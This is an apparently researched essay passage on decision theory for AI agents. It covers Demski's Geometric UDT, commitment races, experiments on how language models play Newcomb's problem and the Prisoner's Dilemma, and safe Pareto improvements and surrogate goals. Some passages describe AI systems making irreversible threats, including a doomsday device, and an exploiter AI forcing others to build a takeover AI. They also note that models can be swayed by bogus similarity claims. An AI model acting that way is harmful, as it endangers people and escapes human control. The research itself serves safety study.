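Demski (2025), in *Geometric UDT*, proposes an alternative to a prior that lags behind the agent's observations. The agent chooses its whole policy in advance, as in UDT 1.1, but treats the choice as a bargain between the hypotheses in its prior, so it can't completely sacrifice one hypothesis for the others. Demski thought his 2024 essay mostly gave motivation and lacked a concrete proposal. He offers the 2025 proposal partly as an explicit model of some of the ideas of Macé and colleagues.

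### The procedure

The agent takes three steps.

1. It divides its prior into hypotheses $H_1, \dots, H_n$.
2. It works out a fallback policy $\pi_b$, which is what it would do if the bargaining failed. Demski uses the policy an updateful agent would follow.
3. For each policy $\pi$, it calculates how much better than the fallback $\pi$ would do if each hypothesis were true. It multiplies these gains together and chooses the policy with the largest product.

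In symbols,

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \prod_{i=1}^{n} \Big( \mathbb{E}[U \mid H_i, \pi] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid H_i, \pi_b] \Big).$$

This is the Nash bargaining solution with hypotheses in place of people. Demski chose it mostly out of habit and thinks other bargaining solutions could work too. In a variant, he raises each gain to the power $P(H_i)$, so that more probable hypotheses get more weight.

The fallback is hard to choose because the hypotheses don't literally negotiate. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) applies the same mathematics to a person who is unsure which moral theory is true. It points out that there is no obvious fact about what would happen if the theories failed to agree, so one has to pick whichever fallback gives sensible results. It considers the worst available outcome for each theory, and a lottery that picks a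 theory in proportion to its probability and follows its recommendation. Demski's fallback guarantees that under every hypothesis, people can expect to do at least as well as if they had built an updateful system.

### What the fallback protects

Demski returns to the AI system that can make 100 points' worth of rainbows or 90 points' worth of puppies, and adds that it can tell whether people value rainbows or puppies within three seconds of being switched on. Plain UDT fails to act on this information only if the hypotheses are nosy neighbours, meaning that under each one, what the system makes in the other possible world matters just as much.

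Values in one world can depend on events in another, because a world can contain facts about other worlds. Somebody in puppy-world might run a detailed simulation of rainbow-world, and mathematics arguably contains good descriptions of both. Someone who cares about what happens in the Game of Life (a simple mathematical model of cells on a grid) in the abstract, and not only on a screen, has values of this kind. Beliefs can have the same effect, such as the belief that Omega simulates rainbow-world and creates or destroys puppies in puppy-world depending on what happens there. Designers could give all such hypotheses a probability of zero, but Demski doesn't want to because human values may well be nosy.

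With two nosy neighbours, the four policies are worth the following.

| Policy | If people value rainbows | If people value puppies | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| Make what people turn out to value | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Make the other thing | 100 | 90 | 95 |

Plain UDT always makes rainbows, so if people value puppies, the system will know this almost immediately and never make one.

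Under Geometric UDT, the fallback is to make what people turn out to value. Always making rainbows would gain 100 under one hypothesis and lose 90 under the other, so the bargain rules it out. No policy here can improve on the fallback under one hypothesis without doing worse under the other, so the agent has no reason to depart from it. The formula gives some other policies the same score as the fallback, including making the other thing and tossing a coin in both worlds to decide what to make. A designer would need to add a rule that breaks ties in favor of the fallback.

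### A trade between worlds

Bargaining can also do better than the fallback. For example, suppose both hypotheses are again nosy, and each product is easier to make in the world where people don't value it. In rainbow-world, the system can make 100 points' worth of rainbows or 180 points' worth of puppies. In puppy-world, it can make 200 points' worth of rainbows or 90 points' worth of puppies.

The updateful fallback is worth 100 if people value rainbows and 90 if they value puppies. If the system instead makes puppies in rainbow-world and rainbows in puppy-world, these figures rise to 200 and 180. The gains are 100 and 90, and their product, 9,000, is the highest of any policy that leaves neither hypothesis worse off than the fallback. An updateful system can't make this trade, because once it has updated on people valuing rainbows, it gives no weight to what it would have made in puppy-world.

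At even odds, plain UDT makes the same trade, which is worth 190 on average, compared with 150 for always making rainbows. The two theories lead to different policies when the odds are uneven. The next table gives rainbows a probability of 80%.

| Method | If people value rainbows | If people value puppies | Average at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateful fallback | 100 | 90 | 98 |
| Plain UDT | 300 | 0 | 240 |
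| Geometric UDT, unweighted | 200 | 180 | 196 |
| Geometric UDT, weighted | 220 | 144 | 204.8 |

Plain UDT goes back to making only rainbows. The unweighted bargain stays the same despite the change in the odds, because the fallback hasn't changed. The weighted bargain shifts a fifth of rainbow-world's production from puppies to rainbows.

### The fair prior and the honest prior

By its own probabilities, the agent in this example gives up at least 35 points on average. Demski points out that its policy still maximises expected utility under a different prior. He calls the agent's actual probabilities its honest prior, and the probabilities that would justify its policy a fair prior.

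The reason is a theorem proved in *Complete Class* (Demski 2018). A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does better under one hypothesis without doing worse under another. The theorem is that, with finitely many worlds and actions, every Pareto-optimal policy is best in expectation under some prior.

With two hypotheses, one can prove this with a picture. Each policy is a point whose horizontal coordinate is its value under the first hypothesis and whose vertical coordinate is its value under the second. An agent that can randomise between policies can also reach every point on the line segment between them, so the points it can reach form a convex region. If a policy is Pareto-optimal, nothing in the region lies above and to the right of its point. One can therefore draw a straight line through that point with the whole region on one side. The slope of the line gives a weight for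 each hypothesis. Scaled to add up to 1, these weights form a prior under which no policy has a higher expected value than the Pareto-optimal one.

The proof only works if the agent can randomise. Suppose three actions are worth (2, 2), (1, 10) and (10, 1) in two possible worlds. The first action is Pareto-optimal among the three, because neither of the others is better in both worlds, but it doesn't maximise expected value under any prior. Tossing a coin to choose between the other two has an expected value of 5.5 in each world, so the first action is no longer Pareto-optimal once coin tosses are allowed.

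In the 80% example, the fair prior for the weighted bargain gives rainbows a probability of 9/14, or about 64%. Under that prior, the bargain and always making rainbows are both worth about 193 points, so an agent that adopted the prior and ignored the bargain might still abandon the puppies. In Demski's original example, the fair prior gives rainbows a probability of 9/19, and all four policies tie. The agent therefore has to bargain before it can identify the prior that its policy fits.

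The prior the agent uses to judge its own design also matters. It expects to gain nothing from becoming a plain UDT agent under the fair prior, but 35 points under the honest prior. In the second case, it is tempted to change itself, much as the agent with a one-year lag was in the repeated mugging.

### Where the product goes wrong

One commenter noticed that two losses multiply to a positive number. This is a problem even in the easy version of Demski's example, where each hypothesis's utility depends only on its own world. Making the wrong thing in both worlds loses 100 under one hypothesis and 90 under the other, for a product of 9,000, while the fallback's product is zero. Taken literally, the formula would select the worst of the four policies. The fix is to consider only policies that do at least as well as the fallback under every hypothesis, as in the figures above.

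The commenter also worried that the weighted variant favours improbable hypotheses when utilities are below 1. This seems mistaken, because measuring utility in different units multiplies every policy's product by the same factor, so it can't change which policy has the highest product.

Directly opposed hypotheses are harder to handle. Suppose the prior in the trading example also includes two hypotheses, one on which people want as many kittens as possible and one on which they want as few as possible. Anything that helps under one does harm under the other, so an acceptable policy must leave both gains at zero. This makes the whole product zero, so the agent is indifferent between the trade and the fallback, even though the trade has nothing to do with kittens. When asked, Demski agreed that a single conflicting pair is enough to cause this.

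A single hypothesis can have the same effect. If its utility depends only on its own world, and the fallback already gives the best possible result there, its gain can't be above zero. The agent could leave such hypotheses out of the product while still rejecting policies that make things worse under them.

This repair fails if the prior is so broad that every utility function in it has an exact opposite. Every change that matters then does harm under some hypothesis, so the agent is stuck with its fallback. Demski expects this to be common with machine learning. He suggests requiring Pareto-optimality only for a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, chosen so that it very probably includes what people really value. Somebody would have to choose the coalition, and if they chose wrongly, the agent could still ignore people's real values.

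### How to divide the prior

The result also depends on how the agent divides possibilities into hypotheses. Some of this dependence is easy to remove. Suppose the agent in the trading example holds even odds but lists the rainbow hypothesis three times under different names. The unweighted formula counts it three times, and the result shifts from (200, 180) to about (213, 158). Greaves and Cotton-Barratt explain why probability weights prevent this. Since $x^a x^b = x^{a+b}$, identical copies that split the original hypothesis's probability between them have the same total effect as the original.

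The weights do not correct for dividing a hypothesis into ones that differ, and the effect can be large. In the counterfactual mugging, if "Omega tosses a fair coin" is a single hypothesis, paying gains an expected $450 over the fallback of refusing, so the agent pays. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, paying loses $100 under heads, so the agent refuses. The division therefore determines what the agent is updateless about, because the agent can accept a loss on one side of a coin for a gain on the other only if both sides belong to the same hypothesis.

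This procedure fits the hope in Demski's 2024 essay that an agent could find out which prior is right and then use that prior updatelessly. Each candidate prior would be one hypothesis, and uncertainty about coin flips would be part of that hypothesis. But the procedure doesn't include a rule for deciding which uncertainties are about the right prior and which are about ordinary coin flips.

Giving an improbable world its own hypothesis can block good policies, because the rule against losses applies to every hypothesis, however improbable. The inhabitants of Lizard World reward updateful behaviour, and the fallback earns that reward in full. If Lizard World is its own hypothesis, the agent never pays Omega on Earth, because paying would lose it the reward in Lizard World. This holds even if the agent gives Lizard World a one-in-a-trillion probability, whereas plain UDT would pay unless the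 reward was enormous. The bargain does stop lizards who want something harmful on Earth from pushing the agent below its fallback there, but it also lets them veto any improvement.

The outcome also depends on how many choices are settled in one bargain. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who is evenly split between two moral theories and faces two unrelated choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million to reduce the risk of human extinction or to support homeless people. The theories disagree about both choices, but the first gives most weight to the donation and the second to the killing. If Jenny bargains over each choice separately, she tosses a coin for each, which is worth 0 on average under both theories, using the values Greaves and Cotton-Barratt assign. If she bargains over both together, she lets two die and gives the money to reduce extinction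 risk, which is worth 9 under each theory.

A Geometric UDT agent should therefore bargain over its whole policy at once, but no real agent can compare all its policies. If it breaks the problem into manageable pieces, it may lose the trades that make bargaining worthwhile. Plain expected-value maximisation doesn't have this difficulty when the choices are independent. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that, for moral uncertainty, bargaining is worse overall than at least one version of expected-value maximisation.

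### The case for simply making rainbows

Another commenter denied that plain UDT makes a mistake. If people would be equally happy to have their values satisfied in either world, whatever those values are, there is no point in finding out which world is real, and the system should make rainbows because they take fewer resources. The commenter suspected that the example seems troubling only because real people instead want the system to follow a good process for working out what they value.

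Demski replied that "50% rainbows, 50% puppies" can mean two things. If it is the best description of what people want, he agreed that the system should make rainbows. If it describes their uncertainty about what they truly value, he said, the best outcome is whatever satisfies their true values, and Geometric UDT comes close to that as long as the system learns well. The commenter answered that nosiness removes the distinction, because people who are unsure of their values but would impose them on every world should still choose the higher average.

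Demski thought the disagreement was about whether an agent should always maximise its explicit estimate of expected utility, or should sometimes prefer an action it knows is better by its true values even though it does not know what those values are. He compared his approach to that of a statistician who wants a method with guarantees that hold whatever the true figure is. In an earlier draft, which he posted with his reply, he partly accepted the commenter's position, granting that the benefit of having the system match its aims to ours depends on our values not being nosy.

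The guarantee is weaker than Demski's reply suggests. Geometric UDT does at least as well as the updateful fallback whatever people value, but it doesn't always beat plain UDT. In the original example, if people turn out to value rainbows, always making rainbows is worth 200 and the fallback only 100. The bargain works like insurance, giving up 100 points if people value rainbows to secure 90 if they value puppies. Someone who would consider a universe without puppies a catastrophe might reasonably accept that trade. But avoiding such a catastrophe ought to be worth more than 90 points, and if the numbers reflected this, plain UDT would protect the puppies too.

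A third reader suggested a simpler fix, telling the system to satisfy the values it observes only in the worlds where it observes them. This makes the hypotheses non-nosy by design. It would work if people care only about their own world, but if they also care about other worlds, it would leave out part of what they value.

### Bargaining inside one agent

When Alice bargains between her hypotheses about Bob, Bob himself is not a party to the bargaining. His interests don't enter the product unless she happens to share them, and her fair prior may differ from his.

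The fallback also gives rivals a way to influence her. Suppose Alice plays Chicken against a predictor and treats the normal and crazy kinds as separate hypotheses. Her fallback is the updateful policy of doing the opposite of her opponent's move, which gets −1 against either. Always daring would gain one point against the normal predictor but lose nine against the crazy one, so the bargain rules it out. Even daring back 11% of the time, just enough to make the normal predictor swerve, would leave her about a point worse off against the crazy one. She therefore keeps the fallback, and the normal predictor dares and wins every time. This happens however unlikely she thinks the crazy predictor is, whereas a plain UDT agent would always dare if she thought he was less than 10% likely.

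If Alice puts both predictors into a single hypothesis, she is back to plain UDT, with the same bargaining power and the same crashes. A winning coalition that leaves out the crazy predictor would make her even more willing to dare, because she would give no weight to the chance of meeting him.

There appears to be no published analysis of what happens when two Geometric UDT agents meet. The Chicken example suggests that they would have a new reason to race, which is to be first to settle how they divide their priors into hypotheses. If Alice and Bob each treat a driver who is fixed on daring as a separate hypothesis, each will give way on seeing the other dare, and they won't crash. But if only Alice merges her hypotheses, and she thinks Bob probably isn't fixed on daring, she always dares and he gives way. If both do this, they crash. Each does better by merging as long as the other doesn't,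 so each has a reason to settle its own division before learning the other's.

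## Whether advanced AI systems would be updateless, and safeguards that do not rely on it

None of the proposals so far removes the incentive to commit early. Soto thinks people are probably wrong to expect the problem to go away because superintelligent AI systems will all be updateless and will therefore coordinate. Soto has heard this argument in discussions of acausal trade and of conflict between AI systems.

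The optimists' claim has four parts. Most superintelligences would have to converge on the same precisely specified degree of updatelessness, and that degree would have to be high. They would all have to adopt roughly the same veil of ignorance to trade acausally. When they met, they would have to reach efficient deals easily, without commitment races. Soto calls this "certainly not looking very likely (> 80%)" and adds that he would "even say it's unlikely (< 50%)". The 80% is his threshold for "very likely", not his confidence that the optimists are wrong. His wording doesn't make clear whether the 50% applies to each part or to all of them together. The difference matters because someone who gave each part an independent 80% chance would give the whole claim only a 41% chance.

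His main reason is that updateless agents with different priors can choose policies that clash, and he knows of no convincing argument that superintelligences will converge on compatible priors. Greater intelligence may not help much, because as a system learns more game theory, the others it bargains with probably will too, which makes its problem harder.

One suggestion is that all agents judge their policies from behind a very simple veil of ignorance, where nobody would want a destructive race. Soto replies that they would first have to coordinate on the veil, and that aggressive commitments could look good even from behind it. For example, an agent that might turn out to be either strong or weak could favour a policy of making harsh demands when strong, if some strong agents have unusual enough values. He still thinks such a veil might mostly solve the problem in practice.

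### Whether selection favours updateless agents

Even if nobody designs AI systems to be updateless, training or competition might favour those that are. Soto uses a betting example to give a reason to expect the opposite. Suppose a gambler has a 60% chance of winning each of a series of even-money bets. Staking everything each time maximises expected wealth, which after ten bets is 6.2 times the starting sum, but leaves the gambler with a 99.4% chance of being broke by then. A gambler who follows the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, stakes only 20% of their wealth each time and never goes broke.

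An agent that always dares is also betting heavily on its prior. An updateful agent avoids crashes, so it might last longer, but it might also lose most of its resources to agents that exploit it. Soto doesn't know which effect is stronger in AI training, in competition on Earth or in dealings between galaxies.

Chicken suggests that selection need not eliminate either kind of driver. With ε at one half, and assuming that two cautious drivers both swerve, drivers who always dare do better than cautious ones when they make up less than one in 19 of the population, and worse above that share. Selection on average payoffs would therefore keep a few of them in the population. Selection also acts on what drivers do rather than on their reasons. An updateless driver whose prior makes crashes likely will adopt a cautious policy and may be hard to tell apart from an updateful one. This fits another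 of Soto's suggestions, that a superintelligence's decision theory may be mostly "up for grabs" and depend on accidents of its training.

A commenter questioned whether updatelessness would be much of an advantage, since an agent can make itself unpredictable by using quantum randomness or a deliberately convoluted decision process. This is a good objection for counterfactual muggings, where an agent may hope to collect the reward without paying, but it matters less in Chicken, where a driver who wants others to give way also wants to be predictable.

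### Learned defences against bullies

Kokotajlo is more hopeful than Soto, but his hope does not depend on AI systems following UDT. He thinks, in a realistic world of many different agents, the best simple UDT-like algorithm might do worse than most people. A capable AI system might instead use a messy collection of heuristics and norms.

Kokotajlo imagines an agent that maximises expected utility but has a nearly absolute rule against being exploited, which could protect it from bullies. The agent checks every situation it considers with a classifier, a learned test for whether something counts as exploitation. A rival with a detailed simulation of the agent could search for demands that the classifier misses, but the classifier could learn to treat any sign of such a search as exploitation too.

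If many agents have defences like this, a bully wastes resources and gets into fights, and others may gang up on it in advance. Kokotajlo also argues that few agents start out as the pure consequentialists of his 2019 post, unless someone builds them that way. Evolution, culture or training will have given most agents some resistance to exploitation. He expects a society of advanced AI systems to handle these problems better than people do, though he isn't confident. He still treats commitment races as one of his main priorities.

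Dai doubts that people are a good model. They give in to baseless threats of hell, their governments often negotiate with terrorists, and many of their philosophers would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. An AI system that learned from people or deferred to them might be no better. Kokotajlo answers that human society mostly works. Most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is rare in most countries because governments suppress it.

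But Dai thinks that future exploitation could be much worse than it is now. Exploiters today have to keep their victims alive to work and content enough not to rebel. A superintelligent exploiter could demand that its victims build an AI system with its values and let that system take over. Kokotajlo agreed that AI systems that defer to humans would be about as good at this as humans, and said this accounts for a good part of the risk he sees of really nasty conflict. Both also worry that future threats will be unlike those people have learned to deal with, which weakens the case for learned defences where the stakes are highest.

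### An optimistic solution and its author's doubts

The post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, last revised in April 2025, argues that superintelligent agents have no reason to rush. An agent needs to commit before it reads the others' commitments, but it can wait to read them until it is ready. It also has to keep its thinking short enough for others to simulate, but this still leaves plenty of time.

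Agents that commit blindly can still clash, so the post suggests limiting the damage. Two agents are dividing a pie, and each decides what share to demand without looking at the other's decision. If both demand 49%, there is no conflict. If both demand 51%, each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each punishment makes the other side's shortfall bigger, but the process settles down with 47% each:

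$$x = 49 - \tfrac{1}{2}(51 - x) \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = 47.$$

The extra punishment discourages agents from risking a high demand. Without it, an agent could demand 70% in the hope that the other agent would give in, and at worst get the same 49% it would have got with a modest demand.

The scheme works well only if the demands are nearly compatible. Under the same rule, two agents that each demand 60% end up with 20% each and destroy the rest. The post assumes that superintelligent agents will guess each other's demands well enough to avoid this.

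The author later became less sure of the solution, and on 13 April 2025 put the chance that it works at 75%, because an agent might accidentally imagine its rival accurately enough to be influenced by it. Three days later the author reported a "potentially fatal flaw". An agent might make one exception to its policy and give way to any rival that fixed its demand before realising that the agent would make this exception. This would avoid some clashes without encouraging such rivals, since by definition they didn't know about the exception when they fixed their demands. But if agents reason like this, those that fix greedy demands in ignorance of the exception will win, and the race may start again. The author still thought the scheme might stop small clashes from becoming disasters.

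### How language models choose

There is some evidence about how AI systems make decisions, although most of it concerns Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma. The main test is DTBench, a set of 537 handcrafted multiple-choice questions about such problems, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Of these, 407 have correct answers, and random guessing would get 40% of them right. In the other 130, the model gives its own view. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the first group correctly, so the best models understand what each theory recommends.

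On the questions about attitudes, more capable models tend to favour evidential over causal decision theory. The correlation was about 0.8 across all the models tested, and its cause is unknown. But evidential decision theory and UDT give the same answer to most of these questions. For example, both recommend leaving the open box in Newcomb's problem. They disagree about paying Omega once the coin has landed heads, which only UDT recommends. A high score is therefore weak evidence about whether a model is updateless.

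Models tend to choose updateless or functional decision theory when asked which theory they prefer, but this may not reveal how they actually choose. In an informal test from early 2026, *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, all seven models chose to take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem. Two of them, including DeepSeek, switched to taking both boxes when the prize in the closed box was cut from $1 million to $1,001. DeepSeek and Grok each calculated that, with a 99% accurate predictor, taking both boxes was now worth about $1,010 and taking one about $991, but Grok still took only the closed box.

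Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested whether models cooperate with others like themselves. They gave nine models a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, told them their similarity to the other player, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%, and sampled ten decisions at each level. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected nearly every time. Six models cooperated more as the stated similarity rose, and reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but never at higher levels.

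The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated mostly out of self-interest. Kundu and colleagues formalize this kind of reasoning by assuming that a player who changes strategy expects the other to make the same change with probability $b$. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs given earlier, a player who abandons mutual cooperation expects a payoff of $b \cdot 1 + (1-b) \cdot 3$ instead of 2, so cooperation is stable if $b$ is at least one half.

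In Chicken, similarity scores mattered mostly when they were low. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a 10% chance of facing a mirror image was enough to make Alice swerve. However, Gemini and Claude also responded to scores that were pure noise, so a rival might be able to win their cooperation just by claiming to resemble them.

Training can also change a model's decision theory. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* (2026) describes an experiment in which the model Kimi K2.6 repeatedly played against copies of itself. A player who cooperated lost one point and gave its copy two. The training compared each attempt's score with the average for its group. If a share $c$ of the group cooperates, a cooperator scores $2c - 1$ on average and a defector scores $2c$, so defectors always average one point more, although the group does best if everyone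 cooperates. After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to say that causal decision theory is correct. On DTBench, 24 of its 130 answers moved from the evidential view to the causal one, and two moved the other way.

The experimenters chose this setup to produce the effect with few resources, and they don't know how strong it would be in ordinary training. The result still supports Soto's view that an AI system's decision theory may depend on how it was trained, since a few dozen training steps changed this model's views on an abstract question. By contrast, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory in all 100 trials.

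Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, found that language models also differed in how they played the Ultimatum game, but that their behaviour was predictable given the size of the stakes and whether the opponent was a human or an AI. None of these experiments lets two models bind themselves before either learns what the other has done, so very little is known about how language models would behave in a commitment race.

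### Reducing the damage from a clash

If AI systems can't be relied on to coordinate, one could try to make their failures less costly. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever their original strategies were. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed an early version in 2016 while working at the centre, which studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems. Formally, let $p$ be the list of programs the agents would have used and $f$ the change. Then $f$ is a safe Pareto improvement if

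$$u_i(f(p)) \ge u_i(p) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every } p \text{ under consideration.}$$

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), written for the centre, gives an example of the problem. Two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some contested resource. Because verifying what the other has done takes time, each may lock in its demand before seeing that the other has done the same. They could promise to back down if their demands clashed, but each might fear that the other would exploit such a promise by demanding more.

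One remedy is simulated conflict, in which the two systems make the same demands as before but agree that if they clash, they will simulate a war and honour the result instead of fighting. Suppose the resource is worth 100 points, a real war would destroy 80 of them, and each side is equally likely to win whatever is left. Each system demands either 60 or 40.

| Demands | Average payoffs with a real war | Average payoffs with a simulated war |
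|---|---|---|
| 40 and 40 | 40, 40 | 40, 40 |
| 60 and 40 | 60, 40 | 60, 40 |
| 60 and 60 | 10, 10 | 50, 50 |

The agreement changes only the last row. If the simulation picks the side that would really have won, the winner gets 100 points instead of 20, and the loser gets nothing either way. The systems don't need a common prior or a common idea of fairness, because the agreement leaves neither worse off under any combination of demands. Since it takes effect only after a clash, the delay in verifying each other's demands does no harm as long as both systems included the agreement in their policies.

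The improvement can still leave the agents in conflict. In another of DiGiovanni's examples, two agents are negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share for its own values, and the other demands 80% and threatens to set off a doomsday device if refused. They could keep these demands but add that, if both have agreed to renegotiate, each will instead try to take over without using doomsday devices. The resulting fight would not destroy everything.

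### Surrogate goals

Another way to reduce the harm from threats is to give an agent a surrogate goal, which offers threateners a harmless target. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can tell the AI agent that bargains for him to mind Alice burning $100 just as much as it minds the adverts. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, she loses $100, but Bob's business is unharmed. If the agent gave the new goal slightly more weight than the old one, Alice would have a reason to prefer the harmless threat.

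This works only if Alice believes that the agent will respond to both threats in the same way. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models can do this, using 101 scenarios that each pair an ordinary threat with an equally costly threat to burn money. Fine-tuning the model on examples of the desired behaviour worked much better than simply instructing it. So did having the model detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary threat, and then respond to the translation in a fresh context that didn't mention surrogate goals. This translation method had the fewest side effects, since it leaves the model's answers unchanged when it detects no surrogate threat. Current techniques can therefore produce roughly the right behaviour, but Alice would also need some way to verify it.

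### Why agents might refuse, or be unable to accept

An agreement that makes a clash less damaging also makes it more tempting to risk one. In the example above, let $q$ be the probability that the other system demands 60. With a real war, demanding 60 is worth $60 - 50q$, which is better than a certain 40 only if $q$ is below 40%. With a simulated war, it is worth $60 - 10q$, which is better than 40 for any $q$. The agreement is safe only if the systems choose their demands as if the war would be real. A system that expects its rival to demand more under the agreement might refuse to take part.

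DiGiovanni considers two ways to rule this out. Under *participation independence*, an agent demands what it would have demanded if its counterpart had not joined the agreement. Under *foreknowledge independence*, it demands what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that its counterpart would not join. An AI system that demands 60% from everyone, but would have demanded only 50% if it hadn't been hoping for an agreement, satisfies the first condition but not the second. DiGiovanni doesn't yet know which condition is needed.

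The agents also have to agree on which improvement to use, which can become another bargaining problem. In 2024 DiGiovanni and colleagues described conditions under which each agent would prefer to join an agreement that leaves nobody worse off than if they had conceded in full. In the 60% example, each system would get at least 40. But the proof assumes that agents commit independently and can verify how each other's programs would have responded to different programs. In a commitment race, an agent may instead announce its commitment to influence the others. DiGiovanni thinks the main argument survives without independence, but has not finished checking it.

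An early updateless policy could rule out agreements to simulate a war instead of fighting it. Suppose an AI system adopts the policy "demand 60% and fight if refused" before it has thought of simulated wars. If a rival later proposes one, the system will still fight unless its policy allows for such proposals. DiGiovanni's agenda treats deciding to follow UDT as a commitment, and sets aside the argument that UDT makes commitments unnecessary. Updatelessness doesn't require the system to refuse, since accepting such proposals might be the best policy under a prior that includes them. An open-minded updateless agent could also revise its policy to allow the agreement when it first heard of it, unless it had already given up such revisions to strengthen its bargaining position.

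Developers could make the same mistake. A rule that an AI system must never change its values without human approval would normally be sensible, but it would prevent the system from adopting a surrogate goal if a war had already killed everyone who could approve it. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't consult people. Surrogate goals also arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments, so the agent still faces a kind of deadline. But agreeing early to simulate a war is safer than settling early on a demand, because an agent can do it without first guessing how stubborn its rivals are.

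DiGiovanni thinks advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without any help. The agenda is meant to make this more likely by finding out what might prevent it.

### Testing for reasoning that rules out agreement

The centre's evaluations test whether models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, or fail to suggest a safe Pareto improvement when one is clearly advisable. They also test for reasoning mistakes, such as misunderstanding the definition of a safe Pareto improvement, being overconfident about disputed questions, or rejecting an agreement because of confusion about the other side's incentives. The centre plans to start with simple conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to other agents.

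According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026*, the centre has published a brief report on its first tests of whether models are willing to make commitments that unwisely rule out these agreements. In *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, DiGiovanni (2026) sets out a workflow for such tests, the next steps, and a rough account of what should count as an unambiguous failure. The work is at an early stage, and the centre says a staff shortage is holding it back. In the agenda, DiGiovanni reports that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with a lot of background, but describes this evidence as anecdotal.

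DiGiovanni also thinks clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and is unsure how much we can learn about future models from current ones. Correcting the failures is also risky, because a model trained to avoid hasty commitments in general might delay the commitments that make an agreement possible. The centre therefore focuses on narrow, unmistakable errors and does not try to change how models bargain overall.
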